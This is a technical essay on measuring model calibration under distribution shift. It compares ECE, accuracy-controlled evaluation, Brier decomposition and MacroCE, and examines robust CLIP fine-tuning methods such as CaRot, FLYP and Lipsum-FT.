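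The slope of ECE against accuracy may change sign between in-domain and shifted data, so a line that predicts shifted ECE has to be fitted to shifted data. In the 2021 study, larger models within a family tended to be worse calibrated on ImageNet but better calibrated under heavy distortion. For fine-tuning, the natural baseline is one pretrained model fine-tuned many times in the standard way, with different learning rates, training lengths and random seeds. Using a handful of published models with other architectures would mix the effect of the fine-tuning method with the models' other differences.

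### Effective robustness, the same idea for accuracy

Research on accuracy under shift faced a similar problem and found a similar answer. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a model that falls from 80% in-domain accuracy to 75% on shifted data, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but only because it started higher, and Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust. They tested 204 ImageNet models and fitted a line that predicts shifted accuracy from in-domain accuracy. The line is straight after a logit transformation, which replaces an accuracy $a$ by $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. They define effective robustness as the distance above the line:

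$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in-domain}}(f)\bigr)$$

Here $\beta$ is the fitted prediction for models without special robustness training. The fit was nearly perfect on ImageNet-V2 ($r^2$ of 1.00) and close on ObjectNet (0.95), so a departure of one or two points from the prediction can be meaningful.

Some datasets don't follow a single linear trend. ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so accuracy on it stays near chance for models weaker than a ResNet-50 and rises steeply for stronger ones. Taori and colleagues had to fit the two groups separately. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) also notes that some distribution shifts follow no linear trend. The baseline also depends on which models the line is fitted to and which in-domain test is used. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*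 (2022) fits its line to fully fine-tuned models, which suits a comparison of fine-tuning methods. Models with different training data have no single obvious in-domain test, so *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) plots the same ImageNet-V2 results against accuracy on ImageNet and against accuracy on YFCC, a collection of photographs from the web. Comparisons of methods that fine-tune one model on one dataset avoid this problem.

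Abe and colleagues found little correlation between in-domain and shifted ECE among single models, so they argue that effective robustness is not a meaningful notion for ECE. A measure based on squared calibration error instead followed a linear trend on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet the models split by architecture into two groups, one with high shifted error and one with low. This is a further reason to plot shifted ECE against shifted accuracy, which Minderer and colleagues found to be strongly related, and to use temperature scaling to correct in-domain ECE.

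### Aligning the outcomes of two finished models

Matching checkpoints by accuracy and fitting trends both need many models. Yang and colleagues compare pairs of finished language models, so they adjust the evaluation data instead. Their framework, accuracy-controlled evaluation (ACE), has three parts.

*Instance alignment* keeps only the questions that models A and B both answer correctly or both answer incorrectly, so their accuracies on this subset are equal. Yang and colleagues then compute each model's ECE on the subset. Across their 40 combinations of model pair and dataset, the subset contained a median of 78% of the questions and never less than 55%.

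*Distribution alignment* keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's predictions. If A has accuracy $a_A$ and the weaker model B has accuracy $a_B$, each of A's predictions gets the weight

$$w_i = \begin{cases} a_B / a_A & \text{if A's answer is right} \\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if A's answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Reweighting gives A's right answers less weight and its wrong answers more, so that A's weighted accuracy equals $a_B$. The weighted ECE uses the sum of weights in each bin instead of the number of predictions. Yang and colleagues recommend weighted ECE as the default measure, with instance alignment as a check.

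*Candidate alignment* pools both models' answers to a question and has each model estimate the probability that each answer is correct. Both models judge the same answers, so the share of correct ones is the same for both. This tests a different skill, because a model that is well calibrated on its own answers can still overestimate another model's answers or favor its own too much.

### Two calibrated models

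Suppose model A gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while model B gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so with enough data both have an ECE of zero. Yang and colleagues don't work through this example, but we can calculate the result from their definitions.

A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Matching B's accuracy of 60% gives A's right answers a weight of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and its wrong answers a weight of 0.4/0.2 = 2, so the weighted totals are 60 right and 40 wrong. A's confidence is still 80% on every answer, so its weighted ECE is 20 points even though the model has no calibration error.

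The other two alignments give different results. Under instance alignment, if A gets right every question that B gets right, then both models are right on 60 questions and both are wrong on 20, so accuracy on this subset is 75%. A is 5 points overconfident there and B is 15 points underconfident. Under candidate alignment, suppose that the models' written answers never match, so the pool holds 200 candidates, of which 140 are correct. If each model gives every candidate its usual confidence, A is 10 points overconfident and B is 10 points underconfident.

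| Comparison | Accuracy it imposes | ECE of A | ECE of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 80% for A, 60% for B | 0 | 0 |
| Instance alignment | 75% | 5 | 15 |
| Distribution alignment, A matched to B | 60% | 20 | 0 |
| Distribution alignment, B matched to A | 80% | 0 | 20 |
| Candidate alignment | 70% | 10 | 10 |

The result of the reweighting depends on which model sets the target accuracy. The formula always matches the more accurate model to the less accurate one, so for calibrated pairs like this one it always favours the less accurate model.

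The formula in the paper's appendix for an overconfident model with constant confidence is confidence minus accuracy, which also gives 20 points (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2). The counterexample meets both assumptions that Yang and colleagues state for the reweighting. Accuracy lies strictly between 0 and 1. The distribution of confidence among right answers, and among wrong answers, also stays comparable when accuracy changes, because A gives 80% to every answer.

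Constant confidence is the extreme case, but a milder version applies to every calibrated model that is ever unsure. Let $\mu_1$ be A's mean confidence on its right answers and $\mu_0$ its mean confidence on its wrong ones. If A is calibrated before the reweighting, its ECE afterwards is

$$(a_A - a_B)(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

Yang and colleagues derive the same expression for the effect of accuracy on the ECE of overconfident models. It also holds for a calibrated model because the weights lower accuracy at every confidence level between 0 and 1, which makes the model overconfident in every bin. If mean confidence is 20 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones, A's weighted ECE in the example is 16 points instead of 20. The weighted ECE reaches zero only if A gives full confidence to every right answer and zero confidence to every wrong one.

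The results on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, are similar. Yang and colleagues used 2,841 of its questions, from computer science, chemistry and physics. The figures below are percentages or points, and use self-consistency, the agreement among ten sampled answers, as the measure of confidence.

| Stronger and weaker model | Accuracy | Weaker model's raw ECE | Stronger model's raw ECE | Stronger model's weighted ECE |
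|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72B and 7B | 71.6 and 49.0 | 13.6 | 6.3 | 19.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B and 8B | 57.6 and 31.6 | 6.8 | 5.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on and off | 85.6 and 70.9 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 88.6 and 76.6 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 12.9 |

All four stronger models were fairly well calibrated on the questions they actually answered. Reweighting raised their ECE by 8 to 13 points, in each case less than the accuracy gap, as the formula predicts. For Qwen2.5 and Llama, it also reversed the ranking. It would be wrong to conclude from this evidence that the smaller models' agreement rates are more trustworthy on MMLU-Pro.

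### What the reweighting can diagnose

The weights simulate a dataset on which A is right only 60% of the time but its confidence on right and on wrong answers keeps the same distribution. This is different from testing whether A is calibrated. A model that gives 80% confidence to every answer would be 20 points overconfident on such a dataset, which is useful to know before a shift happens. There is less need for the simulation once labelled shifted data exists, but it could still serve as a prediction. If reweighting a fine-tuned model's in-domain predictions to its shifted accuracy gives about the ECE measured on the shifted data, then its errors became more common under shift but its confidence in them did not change much.

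Reweighting also helps when both models are overconfident on the original data, as language models often are when they state their confidence as a number. Comparing the models at the same accuracy shows whether one is more confident in its mistakes. Yang and colleagues give an example with partial credit, where correctness is the fraction of an instruction's requirements or a program's tests that the output satisfies. Qwen2.5-72B had a lower raw ECE than Qwen2.5-7B, by 5.8 points on the instructions and 8.0 on the programs. After reweighting, its ECE was higher by 3.1 and 8.5 points. These changes of 8.9 and 16.5 points are about four-fifths of the larger model's lead in correctness (11.0 and 21.5 points). Reweighting therefore removed mostly the contribution of accuracy, and the larger model's remaining disadvantage comes from how confident it is in good and bad outputs.

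A simpler way to do this is to report mean confidence separately for right and wrong answers. Neither figure depends on a target accuracy, and readers can use them to calculate the weighted mean confidence for any target.

### How often rankings reversed

Yang and colleagues count a ranking reversal when the model with the lower raw error has the higher error after alignment. They used the eight model pairs and three confidence measures described earlier. The models in each pair differ in size (Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS, an open-weight family from OpenAI) or in the amount of reasoning (Qwen3 and GPT-OSS). The five question sets ranged from 198 questions in GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) to 2,841 taken from MMLU-Pro.

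In comparisons by model size, the reversal rate ranged from 0 to 53% depending on the setting. One setting that gave 53% (8 of 15 combinations of model pair and dataset) used stated confidence, ECE and distribution alignment. In comparisons of reasoning modes, the rate reached 65% with self-consistency and candidate alignment. Both figures are the highest among many settings, and the 65% rate comes from candidate alignment, which changes the task from answering to judging.

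Sampling noise accounts for some of the reversals. There were 265 reversals in 720 comparisons, which covered three alignments, two error measures, three kinds of confidence and 40 combinations of pair and dataset. When Yang and colleagues resampled the questions 2,000 times with replacement, 122 of the 265 remained reversals in at least 95% of the draws. For ECE, 86 of 120 cases had a reversal under at least one alignment, but only 31 did when the confidence intervals for the raw and aligned differences both had to exclude zero. Each case also had three chances to show a reversal, one per alignment, and by the argument above some of the reliable reversals will have counted against a well-calibrated model.

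Reversals were much rarer when the two models' accuracies differed by less than 10 points. Above 10 points they were common but did not keep increasing with the gap. Robust and standard fine-tuning of the same model often differ in accuracy by less than 10 points under shift, as CaRot and its baseline do, so accuracy differences should reverse fewer rankings there than between a small language model and one ten times its size. They can still account for much of the difference between two methods without reversing their ranking.

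### Total and direct effects

All of these procedures hold accuracy fixed, but accuracy is a mediator, a step on the path from the fine-tuning method to its ECE. The total effect of a robust method on calibration is the difference in shifted ECE between its model and the standard fine-tuned model, each at the accuracy it reaches. The direct effect at accuracy $a$ is the difference there would be if both models had accuracy $a$. It can vary with $a$, so a paper that reports a direct effect should state the accuracy. For CaRot the total effect is 14 points of ECE. If both models are overconfident in every bin, accuracy accounts for about 5 of those points, and the other 9 are a direct effect on raw ECE that temperature scaling fitted on in-domain data might partly remove.

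A direct effect is harder to estimate than a total one because it requires changing a model's accuracy while leaving everything else about its confidence unchanged, and no available intervention quite does that. Stopping a run early changes both accuracy and confidence. The trend in the plane comes from models that differ in more than accuracy. Outcome alignment doesn't change the model, but it selects or weights predictions by whether they were correct. Because calibration compares confidence with correctness, this can create calibration error in a calibrated model. Of the three ways of matching accuracy, comparing recalibrated models that someone might actually use and that tie on shifted accuracy requires the fewest assumptions. If there is no such tie, the plane is the best substitute.

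Someone choosing between two finished models needs the total effect, because better calibration is just as useful to the model's users when it comes through accuracy. A researcher who says that a new loss term makes a model's probabilities more trustworthy is claiming a direct effect, and comparing the two methods without matching their accuracy cannot establish it.

Taori and colleagues ask for both kinds of evidence for accuracy. Besides effective robustness, they report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that an intervention causes. The two can have opposite signs. On a test of small changes between video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, so they did much better than their in-domain accuracy predicted. Their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points for one standard architecture, because the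 training had lowered their accuracy so much that an ordinary network still did better on the shifted frames.

A similar conflict can arise for calibration. Minderer and colleagues calculated the total penalty for a classifier that may decline to answer when its confidence is low, with one penalty for a wrong answer and another for declining. They compared a large BiT network with a small one whose ECE was 0.9 points lower but whose error rate was 8 points higher. The large network had the lower total penalty at every setting they tried, as long as it declined no more than about 70% of cases.

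## Calibration, refinement and accuracy as three separate quantities

Two models can have the same accuracy and perfect calibration and still differ in how useful their confidence is. Suppose that models A and B each get 70 of 100 questions right. A gives every answer 70% confidence. B gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 50% confidence to the other 50, 25 of which are right. Both have an ECE of zero. Someone with time to check 50 answers can check B's less confident half and find 25 of its 30 mistakes. A has the same confidence in every answer, so checking 50 of its answers finds only about 15 of its 30 mistakes.

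A and B differ in refinement, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. ECE doesn't measure this difference, but the Brier score on correctness does. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Each of A's right answers adds (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 and each wrong one adds 0.7² = 0.49, for an average of 0.21. B averages 0.09 on its confident half and 0.25 on the other, for an overall average of 0.17.

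### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster does best on average by reporting the true probabilities. Let $\ell(p, q)$ be the expected loss from predicting $p$ when the true distribution is $q$. The loss is proper if $\ell(q,q) \le \ell(p,q)$ for every $p$, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when $p = q$. The Brier score and the log loss (cross-entropy) are both strictly proper.

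For a single answer that is right with probability $q$ and has confidence $c$, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-c)^2 + (1-q)c^2 = (c-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on $c$, so the score is lowest at $c = q$. The expected absolute difference between confidence and outcome is $q(1-c) + (1-q)c$. For $q = 0.7$ this equals $0.7 - 0.4c$, which is lowest at $c = 1$ rather than $c = 0.7$. A model that minimised absolute error would therefore give 100% confidence to every answer more likely right than wrong, and 0% to the rest.

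### Where accuracy enters the Brier score

Averaging over a test set leads to a split that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973. Group the predictions by confidence. Let group $k$ contain a share $w_k$ of them, with confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and let $a$ be the overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (a_k - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

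Reliability is the squared counterpart of ECE and is zero for a calibrated model. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the overall accuracy. Model A has a single group, so its resolution is 0 and its score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. The accuracies of Model B's two groups are each 20 points from the overall 70%, so its resolution is 0.2² = 0.04 and its score is 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17.

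The split is exact when all predictions in a group have the same confidence. With ordinary bins, the terms may not add up exactly to the score, as *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) notes, because binning ignores variation within each bin.

For weather forecasts, the uncertainty term depends on how often it rains and is the same for every forecaster, but when the event is "the model's answer is right", the term depends on the model. The table applies the split to A, B and the earlier example of a standard and a robust method that both give every answer 75% confidence. The last row shows the standard model with its confidence lowered to 64%.

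| Model | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 | 0.2100 |
| B | 70% | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.2100 | 0.1700 |
| Standard, 75% confidence | 58% | 0.0289 | 0 | 0.2436 | 0.2725 |
| Robust, 75% confidence | 63% | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.2331 | 0.2475 |
| Standard, 64% confidence | 58% | 0.0036 | 0 | 0.2436 | 0.2472 |

The robust method lowers the Brier score by 0.025, entirely because its accuracy is five points higher, which reduces both reliability error and uncertainty. Lowering the standard model's confidence reduces the score by about the same amount without improving accuracy. A raw Brier score therefore cannot separate accuracy gains from calibration gains any better than raw ECE can.

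The log loss, like the Brier score, combines calibration and refinement. Every proper score splits into these two terms, as Popordanoska and colleagues describe, and the scores differ only in how they measure distance. Roschewitz and colleagues found that models fine-tuned from large pretrained ones were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, and that the advantage was especially large on the Brier score. They note that this partly reflects better classification.

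If two models have the same accuracy on shifted data, the uncertainty terms in their Brier scores on correctness are equal. If both are also well calibrated on that data, any difference between the scores is a difference in resolution.

### Scores on correctness and scores on all classes

The uncertainty term $a(1-a)$ is largest at 50% accuracy, so below that point a less accurate model can get a better Brier score on correctness. A model that is right 10% of the time and always reports 10% confidence gets a score of 0.09, far better than B's. Chidambaram and Ge prove an extreme version, in which a classifier is wrong on every input but spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes, with slightly more on its chosen answer. With 1,000 classes, its confidence is about 0.001, so its Brier score on correctness is almost zero.

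They recommend computing the score over the whole probability vector, summing the squared errors for all classes. The always-wrong classifier then scores about 1, because it gives the true class almost no probability. Uncertainty in this version depends only on how common each class is, so it is the same for every model on a given test set. Accuracy still affects the score through refinement, because a model that tells the classes apart better usually also gets more answers right. Researchers who ask a language model for a free-text answer and a confidence often have no such vector, and can only score the confidence against whether the answer was correct.

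### Refinement as the loss left after recalibration

Subtracting resolution from uncertainty gives the refinement error, which is 0.21 for A and 0.17 for B. *Rethinking Early Stopping* describes this quantity in a way that needs no bins. Let $f$ be the model, $g$ any function that replaces its predicted probabilities with new ones, and Risk the expected value of a proper loss. Then

$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g \circ f), \qquad \text{calibration error} = \mathrm{Risk}(f) - \min_g \mathrm{Risk}(g \circ f)$$

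The best $g$ replaces each prediction with the true class frequencies among the inputs that receive that prediction. If B had given 99% and 80% confidence to its two halves, the best $g$ would map these back to 90% and 50%, and the loss would return to 0.17. No $g$ can do better, because its output depends only on the prediction and so must be the same for any two questions to which B gives the same prediction. Part of the refinement error is irreducible, since some inputs are ambiguous. The rest, called grouping loss, comes from giving the same prediction to inputs whose true class probabilities differ.

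Searching over all functions would overfit a finite dataset, so the paper searches only over temperatures and uses the loss after temperature scaling as its estimate of refinement error. This estimate is too high whenever a single temperature cannot correct all the miscalibration. Temperature scaling does not change the refinement of the full probability vector, because one can recover the original vector from the scaled one, but it can slightly change the refinement of the top confidence alone.

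The paper also solves a simple case exactly, in which a linear classifier separates two classes whose features have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread. The direction of the classifier's weight vector determines both the error rate and the refinement error, while the vector's length determines only the classifier's confidence. Calibration error is zero at exactly one length, and temperature scaling sets the vector to that length. Calibration is therefore separate from accuracy and refinement in this case, but accuracy and refinement improve together.

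This estimate puts the paper's advice on when to stop training into practice. The paper compares two stopping rules using two image networks on three datasets, with ten runs for each combination, and applies temperature scaling to the model each rule selects. Stopping at the epoch with the lowest validation loss after temperature scaling led to lower test log loss than stopping at the lowest raw validation loss. Results on tabular data were similar for most datasets with at least 10,000 examples and noisier for smaller ones. The paper suggests that the rule could also help with fine-tuning but does not test this.

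### Comparing models at their best temperature

Five years earlier, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar idea in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They recommended comparing log-likelihoods (log losses with the sign reversed) only after giving each model its own best temperature, and called the result the calibrated log-likelihood. They argue that a network's temperature after training is an accident of the training procedure, and that comparing models at such temperatures can produce an arbitrary ranking.

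In an ensemble of image networks tested on ImageNet, feeding each network a different random crop made the ensemble's predictions more accurate but its log-likelihood worse. After temperature scaling, the ensemble with random crops had a better log-likelihood than the one without. Temperature scaling also removed most of the apparent advantage of Bayesian networks, which average over many plausible settings of the weights. In most cases, ordinary networks then matched them.

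Ashukha and colleagues fitted the temperature without a separate validation set by splitting the test set in half, fitting on each half and measuring on the other, then averaging over five random splits. On in-domain data, this gives each model the best temperature for that data. The same procedure on shifted data would use shifted labels, which makes the result an oracle temperature. The loss at the oracle temperature estimates refinement error under shift. The extra loss at the in-domain temperature is the part of the calibration error that a better temperature would remove. Because the oracle temperature minimises the loss, this extra loss cannot be negative apart from sampling error, so it is easier to interpret than a difference between two ECEs.

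The calibrated log-likelihood still depends heavily on accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, compared with above 0.86 for the uncalibrated version. This is expected, because removing calibration error leaves refinement error, which usually falls as accuracy rises. A method that scores higher on this measure may therefore just be more accurate.

Direct measures of separation are hard to compare across models. Many papers report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Ashukha and colleagues argue that AUROCs from different models are not comparable, because each model makes its own mistakes and so defines its own detection task. B has an AUROC of 0.74. Suppose further training raises B's accuracy on its weaker half to 90% too, and B gives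 every answer 90% confidence. Its AUROC falls to 0.5 and its resolution to zero, although it is now more accurate on the weaker half and no worse on the other. Its refinement error improves from 0.17 to 0.09. Separation is easiest to compare between models with equal accuracy, but even those may be wrong on different questions.

### Reporting a loss with its own calibration error

Chidambaram and Ge want papers to report both a proper loss over all the classes and the calibration error that forms part of that loss. They prove that ordinary ECE, which uses absolute gaps, is not part of any loss in the standard family of proper scores. The version with squared gaps is the calibration part of the Brier score. Estimating calibration for a full vector of 1,000 probabilities is impractical, so they also prove that the calibration error of the top label is a lower bound on the full calibration error.

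The constant-confidence trick described earlier shows why calibration error alone is not enough. They spread the remaining probability equally over the other classes to compute the losses:

| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 9.4 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.6 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| Histogram binning | 82.0% | 5.1 | infinite | 0.272 |
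| Constant confidence | 85.1% | 0.2 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

Both losses give poor scores to the constant prediction and to histogram binning, which replaces the probabilities in each bin with an observed frequency. Binning nearly halves ECE but worsens the Brier score, and its log loss is infinite because it sometimes gives the correct class a probability of zero. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ranks recalibration methods by how much they improve a proper score, because that improvement reflects both the calibration error a method removes and any refinement it destroys. This works well because the underlying model stays the same. When two fine-tuned models are compared, an improvement in the score could also come from accuracy.

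Proper scores also respond weakly to calibration. A uniform gap of 9 points between confidence and accuracy adds only 0.09² = 0.008 to the Brier score on correctness, so the 0.007 that temperature scaling removed is about the expected size. A table of Brier scores alone could easily hide a calibration difference that matters to users.

Chidambaram and Ge plot a band around the reliability curve. The band's width at each confidence level is the loss that remains after subtracting the calibration error, so a model that has lost refinement gets a wide band even if its curve follows the diagonal.

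### MacroCE

Si and colleagues proposed the macro-average calibration error, or MacroCE, as a measure that stays stable when accuracy changes. It averages the error on right answers and the error on wrong answers separately, then gives the two averages equal weight. With $n_1$ right answers, $n_0$ wrong ones and confidence $c_i$,

$$\mathrm{MacroCE} = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{1}{n_1} \sum_{\text{right}} (1 - c_i) + \frac{1}{n_0} \sum_{\text{wrong}} c_i \right) = \frac{1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0}{2}$$

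where $\mu_1$ is mean confidence on right answers and $\mu_0$ is mean confidence on wrong ones. It has no bins, so errors of opposite sign cannot cancel inside one.

The evidence for stability comes from the resampling experiment described earlier. All figures are multiplied by 100.

| Accuracy of the resampled data | ECE | MacroCE |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70.0 | 44.3 |
| 50% | 34.2 | 44.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 45.3 |

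In a second test, Si and colleagues fitted a temperature on data with 90% accuracy and applied it to data with 10% accuracy. ECE rose from 7 to 81, while MacroCE went from 46.6 to 47.4.

MacroCE is stable under resampling because it depends only on $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$, which resampling leaves almost unchanged. The second test also shows that MacroCE can miss overconfidence, since it barely changed even though confidence ended up about 80 points too high. Adding the same amount to every confidence raises $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ equally, which leaves MacroCE unchanged.

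Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its MacroCE is 0.5 because $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are both 0.7. Any constant confidence, even 1% or 99%, gets the same score. Si and colleagues' constant baseline scored exactly 50.0 both in-domain and on shifted questions, which suits their aim of penalising uninformative confidence. Model B is also perfectly calibrated and scores 0.40. For a calibrated model, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$ equals resolution divided by $a(1-a)$ (0.04/0.21 = 0.19 for B), so MacroCE is then a rescaled measure of refinement.

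For other models, MacroCE can reward miscalibration because it uses absolute errors. If B gave 100% confidence on its strong half and 0% on its weak half, where half its answers are right, its MacroCE would improve from 0.40 to 0.26, but its ECE would rise from zero to 30 points and its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.30. Si and colleagues chose absolute errors because squared errors favour middling confidence, which they consider less useful to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. They acknowledge that some applications need middling confidence to express real uncertainty.

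Their results fit this reading. Temperature scaling cut their system's in-domain ECE from 27.1 to 4.0 but moved MacroCE only from 43.6 to 42.5, because a single temperature pushes confidence on right and wrong answers in the same direction. Their own confidence score, which is always 0 or 1 and had the high ECE in the human study, lowered MacroCE to 31.7. It separated right answers from wrong ones better, but its probabilities were still badly calibrated.

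Other papers have adopted the measure. *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models* (2024) reports it next to ECE, so readers can see both quantities. *CATfOOD* (2023), a study of training on automatically altered examples, uses it as an improved version of ECE to judge models on out-of-domain data. Gains on the measure are gains in separation, and are little evidence that predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

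### What better features improve

If a robust fine-tuning method preserves the pretrained model's features, the model can distinguish inputs that standard fine-tuning would make it treat alike, which reduces grouping loss. This directly improves refinement and usually accuracy, but ECE need not fall. For example, two fine-tuned versions of one model could both have an ECE of zero even if only one keeps the feature that distinguishes easy questions from hard ones.

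Preserving features can raise ECE. *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) studied a method that trains the head first and then the whole network. This method changed a language model's features less than standard fine-tuning did and was more accurate both in-domain and on shifted data. But training the head alone made its weights much larger. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the norm of the head was 31, compared with 0.8 after standard fine-tuning. Larger head weights produce larger logits and potentially more overconfidence, which temperature scaling can correct.

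On that task, raw ECE was 21.7 points for the head-first method and 21.2 for standard fine-tuning, falling to 5.5 and 5.1 after temperature scaling. Despite its better features, the head-first method had no ECE advantage before or after scaling. The comparison was in-domain, so it does not rule out a calibration advantage under shift.

Conversely, a method can lower ECE while damaging refinement. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and its Impact on Refinement* (2021) reports that many calibration methods reduce confidence overall, which makes it less effective at separating right from wrong answers, including under natural shifts. This matches the loss of information that Wang and colleagues found with training penalties.

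Better in-domain refinement can nevertheless improve calibration under shift. In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, a model that gave every answer 80% confidence became 12 points overconfident when hard inputs became more common. A model with the same accuracy that gave 95% confidence to easy inputs and 65% to hard ones, matching its accuracy on each, would have kept an ECE of zero because its mean confidence would have fallen along with its accuracy. A method that preserves such distinctions could therefore have lower recalibrated ECE on shifted data for reasons unrelated to its overall level of confidence. This applies only if the model's accuracy on each type of input stays the same. If the shift also lowers accuracy on both easy and hard inputs, both confidence levels will be too high.

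## Image models: do reported calibration advantages survive?

For image models, most of robust fine-tuning's advantage in raw ECE disappears after in-domain recalibration, and higher accuracy can explain much of what remains. The evidence comes from only a few papers because researchers rarely publish recalibrated ECE on shifted data. Oh and colleagues report it in an appendix for CaRot and four other ways of fine-tuning the same CLIP model.

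### How the five methods work

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector. The logit for a class is the similarity between the image's vector and the vector of a text naming the class, times a constant. Standard fine-tuning copies those text vectors into a classification head, then trains the head and the image encoder together on cross-entropy loss without using the text encoder again.

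Kumar and colleagues proposed LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) to reduce feature distortion. It first trains a randomly initialized head on the frozen image encoder, then trains both together. Because the head already fits the pretrained features when the second stage begins, the early updates should distort them less.

FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") keeps both encoders and has no separate head. It turns each labelled image into an image-caption pair by inserting the class name into one of 80 templates, then continues CLIP's original training on those pairs. Within each batch, the encoders learn to match every image with its own caption and every caption with its own image. For an image vector $v_i$ and the batch's caption vectors $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the image half of this contrastive loss is

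$$-\log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot t_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(v_i \cdot t_j)}$$

Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, argued that standard fine-tuning weakens the link between CLIP's two encoders. Their method adds a penalty to the usual loss. At each training step it generates $M = 80$ random strings of text and measures how similar the image is to each one, using both the fine-tuned image encoder (vector $v$) and the original (vector $v^0$). The penalty is

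$$\frac{1}{2M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \bigl( t_m \cdot v - t_m \cdot v^0 \bigr)^2$$

The image's vector can therefore change as long as its similarities to text stay about the same. Nam and colleagues also found that feature distortion explains CLIP's behaviour poorly. They fine-tuned it on the photographs in DomainNet, which also has paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches of the same classes. The features of these other images moved more than those of the photographs, the reverse of what Kumar and colleagues' account predicts.

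CaRot adds two terms to FLYP's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + 0.2\, \lVert W^\top W - I \rVert_F^2 + 1.5\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}}$$

The middle term pushes $W$, the last matrix of the image encoder, towards orthogonality, so that image vectors spread over many directions. The last term is self-distillation. CaRot keeps a second copy of the model, the "teacher", whose weights are a running average of those of the model being trained, the "student". The loss penalises the student when its matching probabilities differ from the teacher's. A training label puts all the probability on one answer, whereas the teacher spreads some of it over similar alternatives, so the term restrains confidence. Oh and colleagues argue that the amount of restraint varies between images, because the teacher's probabilities reflect how hard each image is to match. For example, a dog is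 harder to match in a batch full of wolves than in a batch full of cars.

### The bound behind CaRot

Oh and colleagues derived the two extra terms from a theorem about two-class problems. Let $h(x)$ be the model's predicted probability, and let $\varepsilon(h)$ be the mean squared difference between $h$ and a reference predictor that is perfectly calibrated. Then, with high probability,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{shifted}}(h) \;\le\; \hat\varepsilon_{\text{in-domain}}(h) + \frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}} + \Delta + (\text{a term that shrinks with more data})$$

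Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of their in-domain covariance matrix after every feature is scaled to unit variance. $\Delta$ is the smallest combined error that any single model can reach on both distributions. The same right-hand side also bounds the squared classification error on shifted data plus a term for prediction sharpness, minus 1. Self-distillation is meant to lower the in-domain error, and the orthogonality term is meant to raise $\sigma_{\min}$.

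The theorem needs strong assumptions. The shift may change which inputs occur but not the correct label for a given input. Each feature must have the same distribution in both domains, so that only the combinations of features change. Every pair of features must be jointly Gaussian, and $h$ must be a sum of functions of single features. The proof also assumes that calibration error is larger on shifted data than in-domain. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that real features need not be Gaussian, but point out that the outputs of infinitely wide networks are Gaussian.

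They also call the bound "quite loose", but it holds for every model, however badly calibrated, so it cannot show that one method will do better than another. Scaling each feature to unit variance makes the singular values average exactly 1, so the smallest is at most 1 and $d/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least $d$. For this CLIP model, $d$ is 512, while $\varepsilon$ can never exceed 1.

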